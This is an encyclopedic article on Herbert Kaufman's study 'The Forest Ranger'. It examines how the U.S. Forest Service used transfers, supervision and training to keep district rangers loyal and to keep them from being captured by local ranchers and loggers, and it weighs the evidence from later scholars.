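# Forest Service ranger transfers and loyalty to the organization

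## The rangers, their districts and Kaufman's study

The United States Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, manages the country's national forests. In the 1950s a district ranger ran each stretch of forest, and the agency regularly moved rangers between districts. In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman set out to explain why rangers who worked so far from headquarters still did what headquarters wanted. He argued that transfers, together with selection, training and close supervision, tied rangers to the agency and kept ranchers, loggers and other local people from winning them over. The book became a standard work on how large organizations hold their field staff together, but scholars still dispute how much it proved.

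### The Forest Service around 1960

The rank of ranger is older than the Forest Service. The Forest History Society (2017) traces the model to Bernhard Fernow, who adapted the Prussian system of state forestry in an 1891 report on managing the forest reserves, which later became the national forests. The Department of the Interior first ran the reserves through state superintendents, reserve supervisors and, under them, rangers with their own districts. The Department of Agriculture took over the reserves in 1905, and its new Forest Service kept the supervisors and rangers.

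Half a century later, authority passed from the chief in Washington to the regional forester, then to the forest supervisor, and then to the district ranger, according to *Organization and Management in the Forest Service* (Hendee 1962), a digest of the agency's Manual that Clare Hendee prepared as an assistant chief. Responsibility for results ran back up the same chain. There were ten regions, and 128 supervisors ran the 155 national forests. Each of these four officials was a line officer, meaning that he had authority to decide policy on the ground, and each had one boss. Specialists in timber, range or fire worked in the higher offices and gave the ranger advice and technical methods, but he answered only to his supervisor. If a timber specialist helped to work out how much wood a district should sell and the district fell short, the supervisor took it up with the ranger, not the specialist.

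All this land came to about 181 million acres, somewhat more than the area of Texas. The U.S. Forest Service told campers in its leaflet *The District Forest Ranger* that a single district could cover 50,000 to 500,000 acres (roughly 80 to 780 square miles), and that its ranger had a college degree in forestry or a related field and long experience as an assistant ranger. According to Hendee, the districts did nearly all the forests' recurring work. Large construction jobs, such as roads and bridges, usually went to the supervisor's office. The ranger's helpers ranged from common labourers to professional technicians. In the agency's early years, according to the Forest History Society (2018), rangers' wives also sorted the mail, prepared reports and ran switchboards without pay.

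*U.S. National Forests*, a Time magazine report from about 1959, describes the different work of four rangers. In Upper Michigan, Edwin Youngblood warned a gang of pulp cutters to take only the jack pine that rangers had marked with paint. Ted Seely in North Carolina worried about silt, because three communities and several large mills downstream needed a steady 100 million gallons of clean water a day. George Engstrom checked one of the 22 picnic sites and campgrounds in New Mexico's Carson National Forest and was known for taking litterers to court. Steve Yurich, in the San Juan Mountains of Colorado, flew over his district to look for fires, drove round the camp sites, stopped a logging truck, and then rode up on horseback to inspect the grassland where ranchers would graze 2,800 cattle and 7,000 sheep that summer.

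Yurich's day shows the difficulty best because most of the competing users were on the same land. Sheep and cattle eat what deer would eat, and too many of them strip a slope, so the soil washes into the stream. Logging roads also muddy the water. Campers want the roads but dislike the stumps. All these groups were asking for more. Hendee's figures for 1960 include a record timber harvest of 9.4 billion board feet (a board foot is a plank one foot square and an inch thick), 14 percent of the nation's total. They also include paid grazing permits for about 6 million head of livestock and 92.5 million recreation visits, 11 million more than the year before.

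The Multiple Use-Sustained Yield Act, which Congress passed in June 1960, gave the ranger a principle for settling these claims but no formula. Sustained yield means taking no more from the forest each year than it can keep producing. For timber, that means cutting about as much as grows. Multiple use means managing timber, water, forage, wildlife and recreation together, in whatever combination best meets the needs of the American people, even if another combination would bring in more money or wood. Under these definitions, two honest foresters could reach different answers about the same hillside. The forests' cash receipts reached $148 million in 1960, and a quarter of that, about $37 million, went to the states for schools and roads in the counties that contained national forest land. The people a ranger met at church or at the school board therefore had a financial stake in how much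 he and his colleagues sold.

### What Kaufman wanted to explain

Several hundred men held this post in the 1950s, and later figures give a sense of the scale. *Women Forest Rangers* (Carroll, Freemuth and Alm, 1996) puts the body that the first two women rangers joined in 1979 at more than 620, and the U.S. Forest Service counted about 570 ranger districts and grasslands in 2004. The rangers were scattered over the whole country, mostly out of sight of their superiors, and worked every day beside people with strong views about what they should do. One would expect each district to settle into its own way of running a forest. *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, observes that the Service stayed strongly unified even though it could easily have lost control of its rangers.

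Hendee wrote that the Service had always followed a policy of decentralization, which he defined as putting responsibility and the authority to act at the lowest possible level. A few paragraphs earlier, he had described the whole organization as "an extension of the physical and mental facilities of the Chief". It is hard to do both, because several hundred rangers deciding for themselves would decide differently from one another and from the chief. Kaufman claimed that the Service had found a way for rangers to exercise real judgement and still reach the decisions the chief would have made.

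Kaufman had been studying this question for a decade. His doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, *Field Man in Administration* (1950), examined how a district ranger's behaviour is influenced "within and by" the Forest Service. He used the same three words in *Let's Look Again* (Kaufman, 2017), a short reply to a critic that he wrote in retirement, where he again stated his goal as analysing how an organization influences the people at its lowest level. He credited his curiosity to three writers on organizations, Chester Barnard, Luther Gulick and Herbert Simon. Simon's influence is the easiest to see. Simon held that an organization works largely by supplying the premises from which its members reason, so understanding it requires looking at the choices of particular people.

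Kaufman studied five district rangers in different parts of the country for *The Forest Ranger*, a 259-page book that Johns Hopkins Press published in 1960 for the research institute Resources for the Future. The Talking About Organizations hosts call the study ethnographic because he went into the rangers' own setting and followed how they worked. The Forest History Society's *The Chiefs Remember* (2016) recounts that he later spent a year observing six federal bureau chiefs, whole days at a time, for a 1981 book, and that he included the Forest Service because he had already examined its field officers "in great detail".

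### What five rangers can show

A study of only five districts can trace how an instruction from Washington affects the ranger who has to decide what to do about it, most of which a survey would miss. The districts were in different parts of the country, so a device that Kaufman found in all five was probably not just a local habit. The study is therefore strong evidence that certain devices existed, that rangers felt them, and that they could plausibly produce agreement.

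Kaufman's study of five rangers is weak evidence about how often anything happened across the Service. Assume that all five were free of local influence and, generously, that Kaufman had drawn them at random. If one ranger in ten across the Service had gone over to the local ranchers, a draw of five would still have missed all such men 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). At the usual 95 percent confidence, five loyal rangers would rule out only rates above about 45 percent.

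The sample is even weaker on the main question here, whether the transfers contributed to the rangers' loyalty. All five men worked for one agency, which applied all of its devices to everyone. Kaufman could not compare them with a ranger who stayed in one district for life, or with a second agency that trained and inspected its men in the same way but did not transfer them. His rangers were also very similar to begin with. All were men, since no woman held the post before 1979, and all had studied forestry. Such men might have run their districts in much the same way without transfers. Kaufman was aware of this and counted the selection of such men among the agency's devices, but a study designed this way cannot measure how much each device contributed.

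Despite the book's fame, later scholars have done little to test Kaufman's explanation. Christopher Leman (1981), in *The Forest Ranger Revisited*, interviewed the rangers then serving on Kaufman's five districts, along with many other current and retired employees, to record what had changed since the late 1950s. This tested whether Kaufman's description still held, but not whether his explanation was right. Tipple and Wellman (1991), in *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger 30 Years Later*, also studied change, describing the agency of the 1950s as a relatively closed system that environmental legislation and public involvement later opened up. Forrest Fleischman (2017), in *Questioning Kaufman*, reviewed this literature and found several studies of how the Service had changed after Kaufman's fieldwork, but none that examined whether his account was right for the agency he saw.

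### The plan of the book

Kaufman divided his argument into two parts. "Tendencies Toward Fragmentation" covers the forces that pull the agency apart, and "Techniques of Integration" covers how its leaders hold it together. He gave the first part 66 pages and the second 112, which suggests that the techniques interested him more.

The first part opens with the sheer size and variety of the job and then takes up five pressures on the ranger.

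- **Problems of internal communication.** An instruction from Washington passed through a regional office and a supervisor's office before it reached the district, and reports travelled the same road back. Somebody could misread, shorten or sit on a message at every stop.
- **The norms of face-to-face work groups.** A ranger spent his days with his assistants and his crew. Small groups of this kind settle among themselves how much work is fair and which rules deserve respect, and the good opinion of the man in the next seat can count for more than a circular.
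- **Capture.** This is the state of a field official who has come to decide by the wishes of the local people he deals with, against his agency's policy.
- **Personal preferences.** A ranger might simply care more for elk than for cattle, or more for timber than for either, and lean that way in a hundred small choices without anybody having pressed him.
- **The ideology of decentralization.** The agency itself taught its officers that the man on the spot should decide. An officer who took the lesson to heart had a principled reason to resent instructions.

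A transfer could relieve some of these pressures more than others. Moving a ranger three hundred miles separates him from the ranchers who influenced him and the crew whose habits he had picked up, so it could reduce both capture and the influence of the work group. It doesn't change his fondness for elk or his belief in local discretion, and it has no obvious effect on communication between Washington and the field. If the Service was as unified as Kaufman found it, transfers cannot have been the whole reason.

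The second part of Kaufman's study gives transfers a modest place among many other devices. One chapter deals with preformed decisions, his term for choices that higher officials have already made and written into rules, plans or budgets, so that the field officer only applies them. According to Hendee's digest, the Manual and its companion Handbook sorted all the Service's directives under a six-digit code, timber management alone had 67 forms, and a forest supervisor could add local supplements as long as they did not change the intent of the original.

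The next chapter covers how superiors detected and discouraged departures from policy through reports, the official diaries that rangers kept, inspections, appeals by the public, and sanctions. A section headed "Movement of Personnel" comes between appeals and sanctions. The last of the three chapters covers how rangers were made willing and able to conform through selection of men who would fit, training, and identification, which means taking the organization's aims as one's own and judging choices by what they do for it. Kaufman called the result voluntary conformity, meaning that the ranger does what headquarters wants because he wants it too.

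### What Kaufman left out

Kaufman studied only the administration of the national forests, not the agency's research or its work with states and private landowners. He also declined to judge whether the Service's policies were wise. He reasoned that this was a separate question from whether rangers followed them, since rangers can carry out a bad policy to the letter or wreck a good one by departing from instructions. The distinction is sound, but as a result, unity in his book means only agreement with headquarters. If the Service's leaders had sided with the timber companies and its rangers had all faithfully sold too much timber, the Service would have passed his test equally well.

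Kaufman's other large omission was the agency's dealings with Congress, the President, political parties and national interest groups. He thought them important but "extraneous for the most part" to his question, a phrase that Fleischman quotes against him. Fleischman objects that politics helped to produce the obedience Kaufman was explaining. In his 2017 reply, Kaufman protested that he had never ignored politics, and pointed to the first part of the book, which includes political forces among those the leaders had to overcome. Both men have a point. Ranchers and lumbermen do appear in the book, but chiefly as the ranger's neighbours, who might bring him round to their view of the district. Kaufman mostly left out what they could obtain in Washington from the officials who wrote the ranger's instructions.

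## What it means for a ranger to be captured by his district

Capture is the pressure on Kaufman's list that transfers seem best suited to cure, so how much good they did depends on what capture is and how many rangers were at risk of it. Kaufman put the word in quotation marks in his section heading, "'Capture' of Field Officers by Local Populations", when its use in political science was still recent. Donahue (2005), in *Western Grazing*, traces the theory to the 1950s, when scholars applied it to business lobbies and the commissions that regulated them. Donahue is a law professor who writes as an advocate for taking livestock off the driest public lands.

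### The definition

Kaufman was interested in the individual officer who has come to follow the wishes of local people against his agency's policy. Most definitions of capture describe a whole agency. Oxford Reference, in an entry reprinted in The Wildlife News' *On Agency Capture* (2024), describes a regulator that comes to identify the public interest with the interests of the producers it regulates. *Interest Group Participation in Public Land Planning and Decision Making Processes* (Fairfax, 1994) defines capture as a constituency's control of the agency's agenda.

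In this definition, "has come to" means that the official changed after he arrived. "By the wishes" means that the wishes determine the decision, so he would have done the opposite if the same people had wanted it. "Against his agency's policy" means that a ranger who pleases his neighbours within the rules is not captured. This last condition is hard to apply in the Forest Service because the Multiple Use Act left so much open. A ranger who gives a meadow to cattle rather than elk has seldom broken a rule, so a critic would have to find a pattern of favouring one side across many such choices.

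It also matters whether the definition applies to individual rangers or to the agency. If ranchers have won over the chief, a ranger who obeys him gives them what they want without being captured himself. Evidence that ranchers got their way is therefore weak evidence that rangers were captured.

### How a ranger comes to take the ranchers' side

A ranger lived in or near a small town where the ranchers with permits to graze stock on the forest were often the leading citizens. Marion Clawson, the first director of the Bureau of Land Management, which runs most of the other federal grazing land in the West, wrote that many of the region's oldest and best-known families were ranchers. He thought this gave a small industry unusual leadership and prestige, as Donahue recounts. The ranger's standing in the town depended partly on these families.

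The ranger's work also depended on the ranchers. Ray Neiwert, who retired in 1997 after 27 years in the Service, recalled in a 2003 interview that on his first district only he and the ranger worked in the field, covering a million acres, or nearly 800 square miles each. Two men cannot watch every herd on that much land, so they have to rely on the ranchers for much of their information about how many cattle are out and where. Checking up on the ranchers damages goodwill. They were angry when Neiwert took part in a cow count in the autumn of 1989. On paper the ranger had the power, since he set the limit on each rancher's herd. Apple (1997), in *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests*, describes these dealings as mostly one-way, with the ranger as the local expert and authority. But a ranger who used that authority harshly would find the rest of his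 job harder.

The ranger also heard from opponents of grazing cuts far more often than from supporters. Ranchers had strong reasons to object. On BLM land, Donahue explains, buyers of a ranch paid for the number of animals its permit allowed, so a cut lowered the sale price, and even ranchers who rarely grazed that many fought any reduction. The people who would gain from a cut, such as residents of a downstream town who wanted clear water, each had less at stake and lived farther away. Headquarters made its case in manuals and circulars, or when an inspector came.

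Over a few years, a ranger might grant a series of small, reasonable requests. He knew which family would have to sell if he cut its herd, but not of anyone who would be worse off if he left it alone. Eventually he might equate the ranchers' interests with the community's, and the community with the public he served. Talking About Organizations calls this "going native," when a ranger cares more about what local people want than about what the Service wants. He may never feel disloyal, which makes capture hard for his superiors to notice and for him to correct.

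This account is plausible, but it describes only a tendency. Familiarity can also lead to distrust, as when a ranger catches the same man overstocking every summer. Nobody measured how often each happened among rangers in the 1950s.

### Bribery, responsiveness, local knowledge and co-optation

A bribed ranger also does what a rancher wants against policy, but he does it for money and stops when the payments stop. A captured ranger asks for nothing and believes he is right, so he may record his decisions candidly in his diary, where a careful inspector could find them, while a bribed ranger has to hide his. In practice, the two can overlap where officials and residents have close ties. U4's *Ranger identities and community relationships*, a study of forest rangers in Assam in northeast India, describes men caught between conflicting roles and argues against treating rangers and poachers as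 separate groups. It also notes that there is little conservation research on why rangers engage in corrupt practices.

Part of a ranger's job is to respond to the public. If hunters ask him to leave a road open for another month and nothing in his instructions prevents it, he should probably agree. He is captured only when he would grant the request even though policy forbids it, or when he always grants the requests of the same few people at the expense of others whom policy tells him to consider. The Service told its officers to make decisions locally, so it wanted local people to have some influence.

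A ranger is captured when he acts on the wishes of local people instead of the agency's, which is different from knowing his district well. The agency wanted rangers to have local knowledge from the start. The Forest History Society notes that the agency's 1906 rule book expected rangers in Arizona and New Mexico to know enough Spanish to do business with residents. But local knowledge and capture are hard to separate, because the people who know the range best usually make their living from it. Donahue describes a version of capture theory in which an industry can capture an agency just by supplying, year after year, most of the information the agency uses.

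Co-optation begins with the agency's leaders. Philip Selznick gave the best-known account of it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that built dams and sold electricity from the 1930s. He defined co-optation as bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or existence. The Authority gained local support by running much of its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers. These partners were close to the better-off farmers, and the Authority's farm policy shifted towards what those farmers wanted.

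Fifty years later, in the talk reprinted as *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), Selznick still warned against letting co-optation compromise too many of an organization's goals. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the Authority's early years, disputes his history and emphasizes New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination".

The difference between co-optation and capture is clearer on the federal grazing lands outside the forests. After the Taylor Grazing Act of 1934, the Interior Department's new grazing office let permit holders in each district elect an advisory board, which decided who would get permits. The office's first director, a Colorado rancher named Farrington Carpenter, reported that officials followed the boards' advice in 98.3 percent of cases. According to Donahue, in 1947 the boards also paid the salaries of some BLM employees out of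 fees meant for improving the range. An official who followed his board's advice was doing what his agency had told him to do, so he was obedient by Kaufman's standard, though scholars often cite these lands as the standard case of capture. Transferring him would have changed nothing, because his replacement would have faced a board with the same powers.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a supervisor orders a ranger to cut a rancher's herd from 300 cattle to 240 because a survey shows that the grass is failing. The rancher objects that the survey was done at the end of a drought. The ranger rides over the land, finds that the grass has recovered, and delays the cut. He has disobeyed an order and done what the rancher wanted, but he has not been captured, because the policy behind the order was to match the herd to the range, and he based his decision on the condition of the range. One can test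 this by asking whether he would have decided the same way if a stranger had shown him the same grass, and whether he told his supervisor why he delayed.

A single honest decision like this is easy to defend, but a long run of them can still go wrong. For example, a survey might set limits of 80 cattle on five ranges and 120 on five others, when each of the ten can feed 100. The ranchers whose limits are too low complain, and the scrupulous ranger checks and raises each limit to 100. The ranchers whose limits are too high say nothing. The district now carries 1,100 cattle on land that can feed 1,000, although the facts supported every decision the ranger made. An outsider would see a ranger who gives way to every complaint and a range that is 10 percent overstocked, and might well conclude that he had been captured. The district needs a new survey of the five ranges that nobody complained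 about. Moving the ranger would not help, because ranchers in his next district would also complain only when the error hurt them.

A second ranger enforces policy strictly, but only against newcomers. When a family that arrived last year lets its cattle stray, he writes it up. When the old families do the same, he speaks to them privately or ignores it. Each report he files is correct, so a superior who reviews them will find nothing wrong. Yet the policy was to enforce the limits on everyone, and he has set it aside for the people whose opinion matters to him. He has been captured by one group of local people rather than by the district as a whole.

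Old families had long treated newcomers this way themselves. Donahue describes early stockmen's associations that kept newcomers out of their corrals and roundups, and one that demanded a $3,000 deposit from anyone who wanted to run cattle in its area. Clawson thought the industry's influence was greatest in preventing measures it opposed. If he was right, capture will mostly take the form of inaction, which rangers seldom report. But even a ranger who isn't captured may act against newcomers more often, because they don't know the rules and so break more of them. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to count the violations by newcomers and by old families, then compare the share of each that the ranger acted on.

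The third ranger already agrees with the loggers when he arrives. He may have grown up in a sawmill town, or learned in forestry school that leaving an old tree uncut wastes it. The district can't have captured him, because nobody there changed his mind. If his views go against policy, they are among the personal preferences that Kaufman listed as a separate pressure. If the Service shares his views, he is a loyal officer, and any complaint about those views is a complaint about the Service.

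Paul Culhane's *Public Lands Politics* (1981), a study of the Forest Service and the BLM, reports that early employees of the Grazing Service, one of the two agencies merged to form the BLM, tended to be former ranchers or ranchers' sons. A study that only compared officials' opinions with their neighbours' would count such men as captured, even though they already held those opinions when they joined.

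### Whether the rangers were captured

The magazine High Country News states the popular view that agencies always end up captured to some degree by the interests they serve, and says that after the Second World War ranchers, loggers, miners and drillers "called the shots". Scholars have made the same claim most strongly about the BLM. In *Politics and Grass* (1960), Phillip Foss called the advisory boards, the agency's managers and the western legislators who decided grazing policy "a special private government". Fairfax objects that his argument was nearly circular, because he studied only grazing and found that livestock interests dominated it. She also notes that the National Park Service has a constituency at least as uniform and powerful as the BLM's ever was, but few people describe it as captured. This suggests that some writers use the word mainly for influence they dislike.

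Culhane did the most direct test, using field research from the 1970s on the Forest Service, the BLM, and the groups that wanted something from them. He compared district rangers with their BLM counterparts, the area managers. He examined whom each dealt with locally, how much influence participants thought one another had, and how that influence related to decisions about how much use of the land to allow. The comparison is useful because both agencies leased grass to ranchers in the same western states, but the BLM had a much weaker tradition of professional independence. It did not begin requiring most of its technicians to have range management degrees until around 1960. If ranchers had captured either group, one would expect it to be the BLM's managers.

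Donahue disagrees with Culhane but quotes his conclusions in detail. Culhane defined capture as the case where an agency facing a hostile and uniform constituency comes to identify with it and abandons its proper mission, and he wrote that neither agency he studied fitted that description. He called the simplest version of the theory "plainly wrong" because it falsely assumes that a local official hears only from ranchers and loggers, and that the people he hears from largely determine what he does. Culhane found that the constituencies were more mixed. A ranger who faces hikers and hunters as well as ranchers is harder to capture, because each group will object if he sides with another.

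Culhane's results on grazing are less reassuring. Grazing leases in his study averaged 112 percent of carrying capacity, the amount of stock the land can support without damage. On average, ranchers would have had to remove about one animal in nine to reach that level. Culhane conceded that a large local livestock constituency, or a smaller one with good access or strong views, could "stave off" such cuts. Donahue thinks this contradicts his verdict. Culhane's definition of capture does set a high bar, because an official could give way in every grazing dispute and still not have abandoned his agency's mission.

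But the overstocking doesn't show the officials' motives. The honest ranger with the faulty survey ended up at 110 percent. An official may also have wanted to reduce grazing and been overruled. Donahue writes that permit holders on BLM land usually fought reductions through their senators, and Neiwert recalled politicians pressing the supervisor of Idaho's Sawtooth National Forest in 1997. Ranchers who can get a decision reversed in Washington have less need to win over the ranger, and a ranger who is overruled this way hasn't been captured.

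If, as Culhane found, officials in an agency with a weaker professional tradition also escaped capture, then competing local groups may explain some of the independence that Kaufman credited to the Forest Service's training, inspection and transfers. But Culhane did his research in the 1970s, when environmental groups had become active and new laws had given the public more say. In the 1950s fewer such groups existed to balance the ranchers, so the agency's own methods may have mattered more. The evidence for those earlier years is mostly testimony. Apple cites Michael Frome's 1984 judgement that the Service managed millions of acres without giving in to dominant local groups, while Donahue holds that both agencies regulated grazing laxly until somebody sued them.

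A 1976 law requires each national forest to write a land-use plan with public participation. Paul Sabatier, John Loomis and Catherine McCarthy (1995) asked how far the Service's planning decisions reflected control from above, the norms of the forestry profession, local constituencies, or the agency's interest in a larger budget. According to Apple's summary, local "amenity coalitions," which wanted wildlife, wilderness and recreation rather than timber or grazing, had more influence than Congress or the Service's national office.

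This result seriously challenges Kaufman's picture of a unified agency, at least for the period after he wrote. If local people affect a forest's plan more than headquarters does, forests in different places will be managed differently. The result is weaker evidence of capture, because Congress had told the Service to consult the public, and a forest supervisor who changed his plan after a public meeting was following policy. The land may also explain part of the pattern. People who care about scenery tend to settle near scenic forests, and foresters might have planned less logging there anyway.

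*Diverse stakeholders and their interests matter to the U.S. Forest Service* (2023) gives a similar account of the following decades. It begins with the Service's move from timber towards recreation and ecosystem management after the 1980s, which happened without any major change in the substance of national forest policy. Over the same years many forests gave the public more opportunity to influence their plans, and in 2012 the Service wrote that practice into its rules. This kind of pressure does not depend on a ranger's friendships, because coalitions apply it through public meetings and remain in place when a new ranger arrives.

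## How the transfers worked and what they were for

In the 1950s most districts got a new ranger every few years. The Forest History Society's *New Faces, Changing Values* gives the interval as two to three years in its summary of Kaufman. *Men Who Matched the Mountains*, a history of the Service in the Southwest, describes rangers who moved so often that the staff directories were out of date almost as soon as they appeared. If about 600 rangers each stayed two and a half years, the Service moved about 240 of them a year, or nearly one every working day.

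### From local men to career officers

The first rangers usually came from the country they looked after. Gifford Pinchot, the first chief, promised to hire only "western people", according to Hartwell's *Remembering the Good Old Days*, a study of memoirs by retired rangers in the northern Rockies. Under a regulation in the U.S. Forest Service's *The National Forest Manual* (1912), officials were to choose rangers, when practicable, from citizens of the forest's state.

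Early rangers had to impose rules on people who had always cut timber and grazed stock as they pleased. Local men were useful because, as the U.S. Forest Service's *Forest Reserves and Forest Rangers* points out, they could explain the rules to their own friends and neighbours. The agency's early leaders therefore valued local ties that later leaders wanted to weaken.

The memoirs give little sign that these ties made the rangers lenient. Hartwell finds that the rangers described local people as ignorant and hostile, and one recalled refusing a trespasser's bribe and reporting it. But they wrote decades later, for colleagues and younger rangers, and Hartwell argues that their memories followed whatever idea of manhood was current when they wrote. The memoirs are therefore better evidence of how old rangers wanted to be remembered than of how they had treated their neighbours.

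In the mid-1930s the Service began requiring a degree in forestry or a related field for professional appointments. The change let in men from anywhere in the country and shut out most ranch hands. Some of the old rangers resented it, and those who wrote memoirs in the 1950s portrayed the college men as spoiled and full of talk.

Transfers date back to the Service's early years. The Forest History Society's *The Lure of the Forest* (2017), on the Service's early employees in California, lists "numerous transfers" among their hardships, along with seasonal layoffs, isolation and low pay. But some old-timers in the Southwest turned down office jobs and stayed in one place when they could. By the 1950s, a ranger who wanted a career had to expect to move.

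### Who moved and who decided

The Service mainly moved its professional officers, meaning the rangers, their forester assistants and the specialists in the supervisors' offices. Many of the people under them stayed where they were. *Men Who Matched the Mountains* describes three generations of one family on the Jemez district in New Mexico. Pete Sandoval worked there on trails and fire control for 13 years until 1938, his son Simon spent most of 31 years as a fire lookout, and Simon's son Carlos became the fire dispatcher. Any new ranger at Jemez depended on people who had worked for several of his predecessors.

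A transfer replaces the officer but leaves the staff who teach his successor how the place works, and those staff could have a lot of influence. When Charles Shinn, the supervisor of the Sierra forest in California, retired in 1911, his wife Julia stayed on as a paid clerk until 1923. According to the Forest History Society, the rangers relied on her advice so heavily that the new supervisor had to order them to bring their problems to him. If local habits or sympathies had taken hold among the staff, the next ranger would encounter those habits and sympathies as soon as he arrived.

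A forest supervisor had authority only over his own forest, so a move from one forest to another needed the consent of someone above both supervisors, normally the regional forester. Gerald Williams, a historian of the Forest Service, found that some chiefs wanted more transfers and others fewer, and that the Service moved families less often when money was short.

The Forest Service combined transfers with promotion from within. Brown and Harris (1992), in *The United States Forest Service*, name three of the practices that Kaufman described: hiring mainly from one profession, promoting from within, and regular "lateral and diagonal transfers". A lateral transfer moves an officer to a post of the same rank, while a diagonal one combines a lateral move with a promotion. Williams calls mobility a prerequisite for advancement. John Hall, a supervisor in New Mexico, was a rarity because he had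 never served as a ranger.

An officer who refused to move therefore put his promotion at risk. That risk mattered little to a man who already had the job he wanted. C. A. Merker, who spent nearly 40 years in the Service, said it had only two ideal jobs, ranger and forest supervisor. But refusal could also damage a man's reputation. According to the Forest History Society, a forester who questioned how the agency did things might become known as a troublemaker.

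In practice, rangers did not always move every two to three years. Fred Swetnam earned his degree in 1950 and started as an assistant ranger in northern New Mexico. He was ranger on two districts over three years, stayed seven years on a third, and then moved to Jemez, where he told an interviewer that he would hate to leave. His superiors evidently did not object to a long stay, and it did not end his career.

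### One opening and four moves

Some time after June 1952, a Utah newspaper carried *New Assignments Made in Forest Service Personnel*, in which Albert Albertson, the supervisor of the Dixie National Forest, announced that Ranger P. Max Rees was leaving to take over the Montpelier district on the Caribou forest in Idaho. Rees grew up in Inkom, Idaho, and earned a degree in range management at the state agricultural college in Utah. He served in the Navy in the Pacific and worked briefly for the Soil Conservation Service before becoming a ranger on the Nevada National Forest. In 1948 he moved to the Dixie, where he ran the Panguitch Lake and Powell districts, one after the other. He had therefore spent about four years or more on the two, an average of at least roughly two years on each.

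His departure was one of four linked moves:

1. Rees left Powell for Montpelier.
2. S. Lawrence Cuskelly left the Heise district, on Idaho's Targhee forest, to replace Rees at Powell.
3. Joseph Peters left a timber post in the Dixie supervisor's office to replace Cuskelly at Heise.
4. R. Boyd Leonard left the Salmon forest in Idaho to replace Peters in the office.

Somebody then had to replace Leonard. Albertson gave two reasons for the moves, filling vacancies and broadening the men's experience. The need to fill vacancies only partly explains them, because the Service could have sent Peters straight to Montpelier and left Rees and Cuskelly where they were. That would have taken two moves instead of four. Perhaps Montpelier needed an experienced ranger. But Peters had also spent three and a half years as the assistant ranger at Powell, so he already knew the district that the Service gave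 to Cuskelly. The Service sent him to run a district in another state instead.

The same reasoning applies to the whole Service. Suppose a man spent ten years as a ranger before he was promoted, changed jobs or retired. About 60 of 600 rangers would then leave the rank each year. If the Service made 240 moves a year, the other 180 were transfers between districts, each of which filled one vacancy and opened another. Vacancies alone did not require the Service to move its rangers this often, so it must have chosen to.

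The notice also shows that a transfer could take a man back to familiar country. Inkom and Montpelier are both in south-eastern Idaho, so Rees would be working much nearer to where he had grown up, and Leonard had served on the Dixie before. If transfers were meant to leave officers without local ties, these two only partly did so.

### Promotions, punishments and office moves

Of the four men, only Peters clearly rose in rank, becoming a district ranger for the first time. Rees and Cuskelly kept the same title in a new place. A promotion and a lateral move both take a man away from local people who may have influenced him, so the difference matters little for capture. It matters more for loyalty, because a promoted man may be grateful for the better job. Even if promoted rangers were more loyal than the rest, that alone would not show that moving had made them more loyal.

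A transfer could also be a punishment. The 1912 manual of the U.S. Forest Service lists transfers among its disciplinary measures, along with reprimands, suspensions, demotions and removal. An officer who thought such a measure unfair could appeal through his superiors to the chief, and from there to the Secretary of Agriculture.

When everyone moves regularly, it is hard to tell which moves are punishments. A supervisor could transfer a careless ranger and say the move would broaden his experience. He could do the same to a strict ranger because ranchers had complained, which would give the ranchers what they wanted even though transfers were supposed to protect the Service from them. A fixed term would make such moves easier to spot, since they would come early, but stays varied as widely as Rees's and Swetnam's, so an early transfer could pass as routine.

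Relocating an office, as the Service did in 2026, differs from transferring a ranger because the post itself moves, and the staff must follow it or give up their jobs. Those who move keep the same colleagues and working habits, and no successor brings a fresh view to the old post.

### What the moves asked of families

Cuskelly had a wife and two children, who were to come with him to Panguitch, and Leonard had three children. At one move every two and a half years, a child would have lived in about seven places by the age of 18. Many families moved less often. The Swetnams brought up four children over 19 years on ranger districts, including one stay of seven years.

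The Service usually provided a house, but it could be in poor condition. *Men Who Matched the Mountains* reports that Walter Graves, who became a ranger in 1939, lived in five of these houses and found only one in good condition. In the 1940s he laid new oak floors in the house at his Arizona station. Termites ate the wood, and about three years later a ranger's wife's vacuum cleaner fell through the floor. By the time the book appeared, the Service was replacing such houses, but its Southwestern region had money for only about one complete ranger station a year.

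Wives still did unpaid work for the Service in the 1950s. Mrs Swetnam had grown up in a city. One of her husband's early posts was a one-man station in southern New Mexico, where the plumbing failed and she feared that rattlesnakes would bite the baby. She answered the telephone, passed orders to the fire guards, watched for fires and cooked for emergency crews.

Superiors judged the wives as well. Bob Wolf, a retired forester recalling the 1950s and 1960s, said his first efficiency rating was excellent except for a remark that his wife was not very sociable. She had missed the teas that the ranger's wife gave because she worked at a hospital sixty miles away. When she saw the report, she went to the ranger's office and demanded that the Service either pay her or leave her out of it. A wife with her own profession had the most to lose from the transfers, since she would have to find a new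 job near each remote station.

Marian Leisz, whose husband was also a forester, remembered the same life fondly. There were monthly picnics in summer, and three families on one station might have fifteen children between them. After the first move or two, she told the Forest History Society, "every time we moved there was someone there we had known earlier". Her account probably represents the couples who stayed better than those who left. According to the same history, rangers in the early years whose wives would not help tended to leave the Service soon. If that was still true in the 1950s, the couples who remained were those who could put up with moving.

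### Which effects the Service intended

The Service said openly that it transferred rangers to broaden their experience. Albertson told the newspaper this, and *Men Who Matched the Mountains* gives the same reason. A man who had managed both dry cattle range and heavy timber was better prepared to supervise a forest that contained both. Williams adds that the moves gave future leaders a national view of the agency and let their superiors judge them in several posts.

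Reducing local pressure was probably a purpose too. Apple reports that Kaufman described the frequent transfers as designed both to widen rangers' experience and to make them less subject to local pressure. Williams likewise says that mobility weakened an officer's ties to one community, so that he would decide by national priorities. Albertson did not mention this purpose, but a supervisor would be unlikely to tell a local newspaper that he was moving the ranger before its readers could win him over. Apple and Williams wrote decades later, so their accounts are better evidence of how people in the Service came to understand the practice than of why it began.

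Preventing rangers from "going native" was only one purpose of the transfers, though the podcast Talking About Organizations gives it as the whole explanation. The reason the Service gave in public was training, and Kaufman also counted transfers among the devices for detecting departures from policy.

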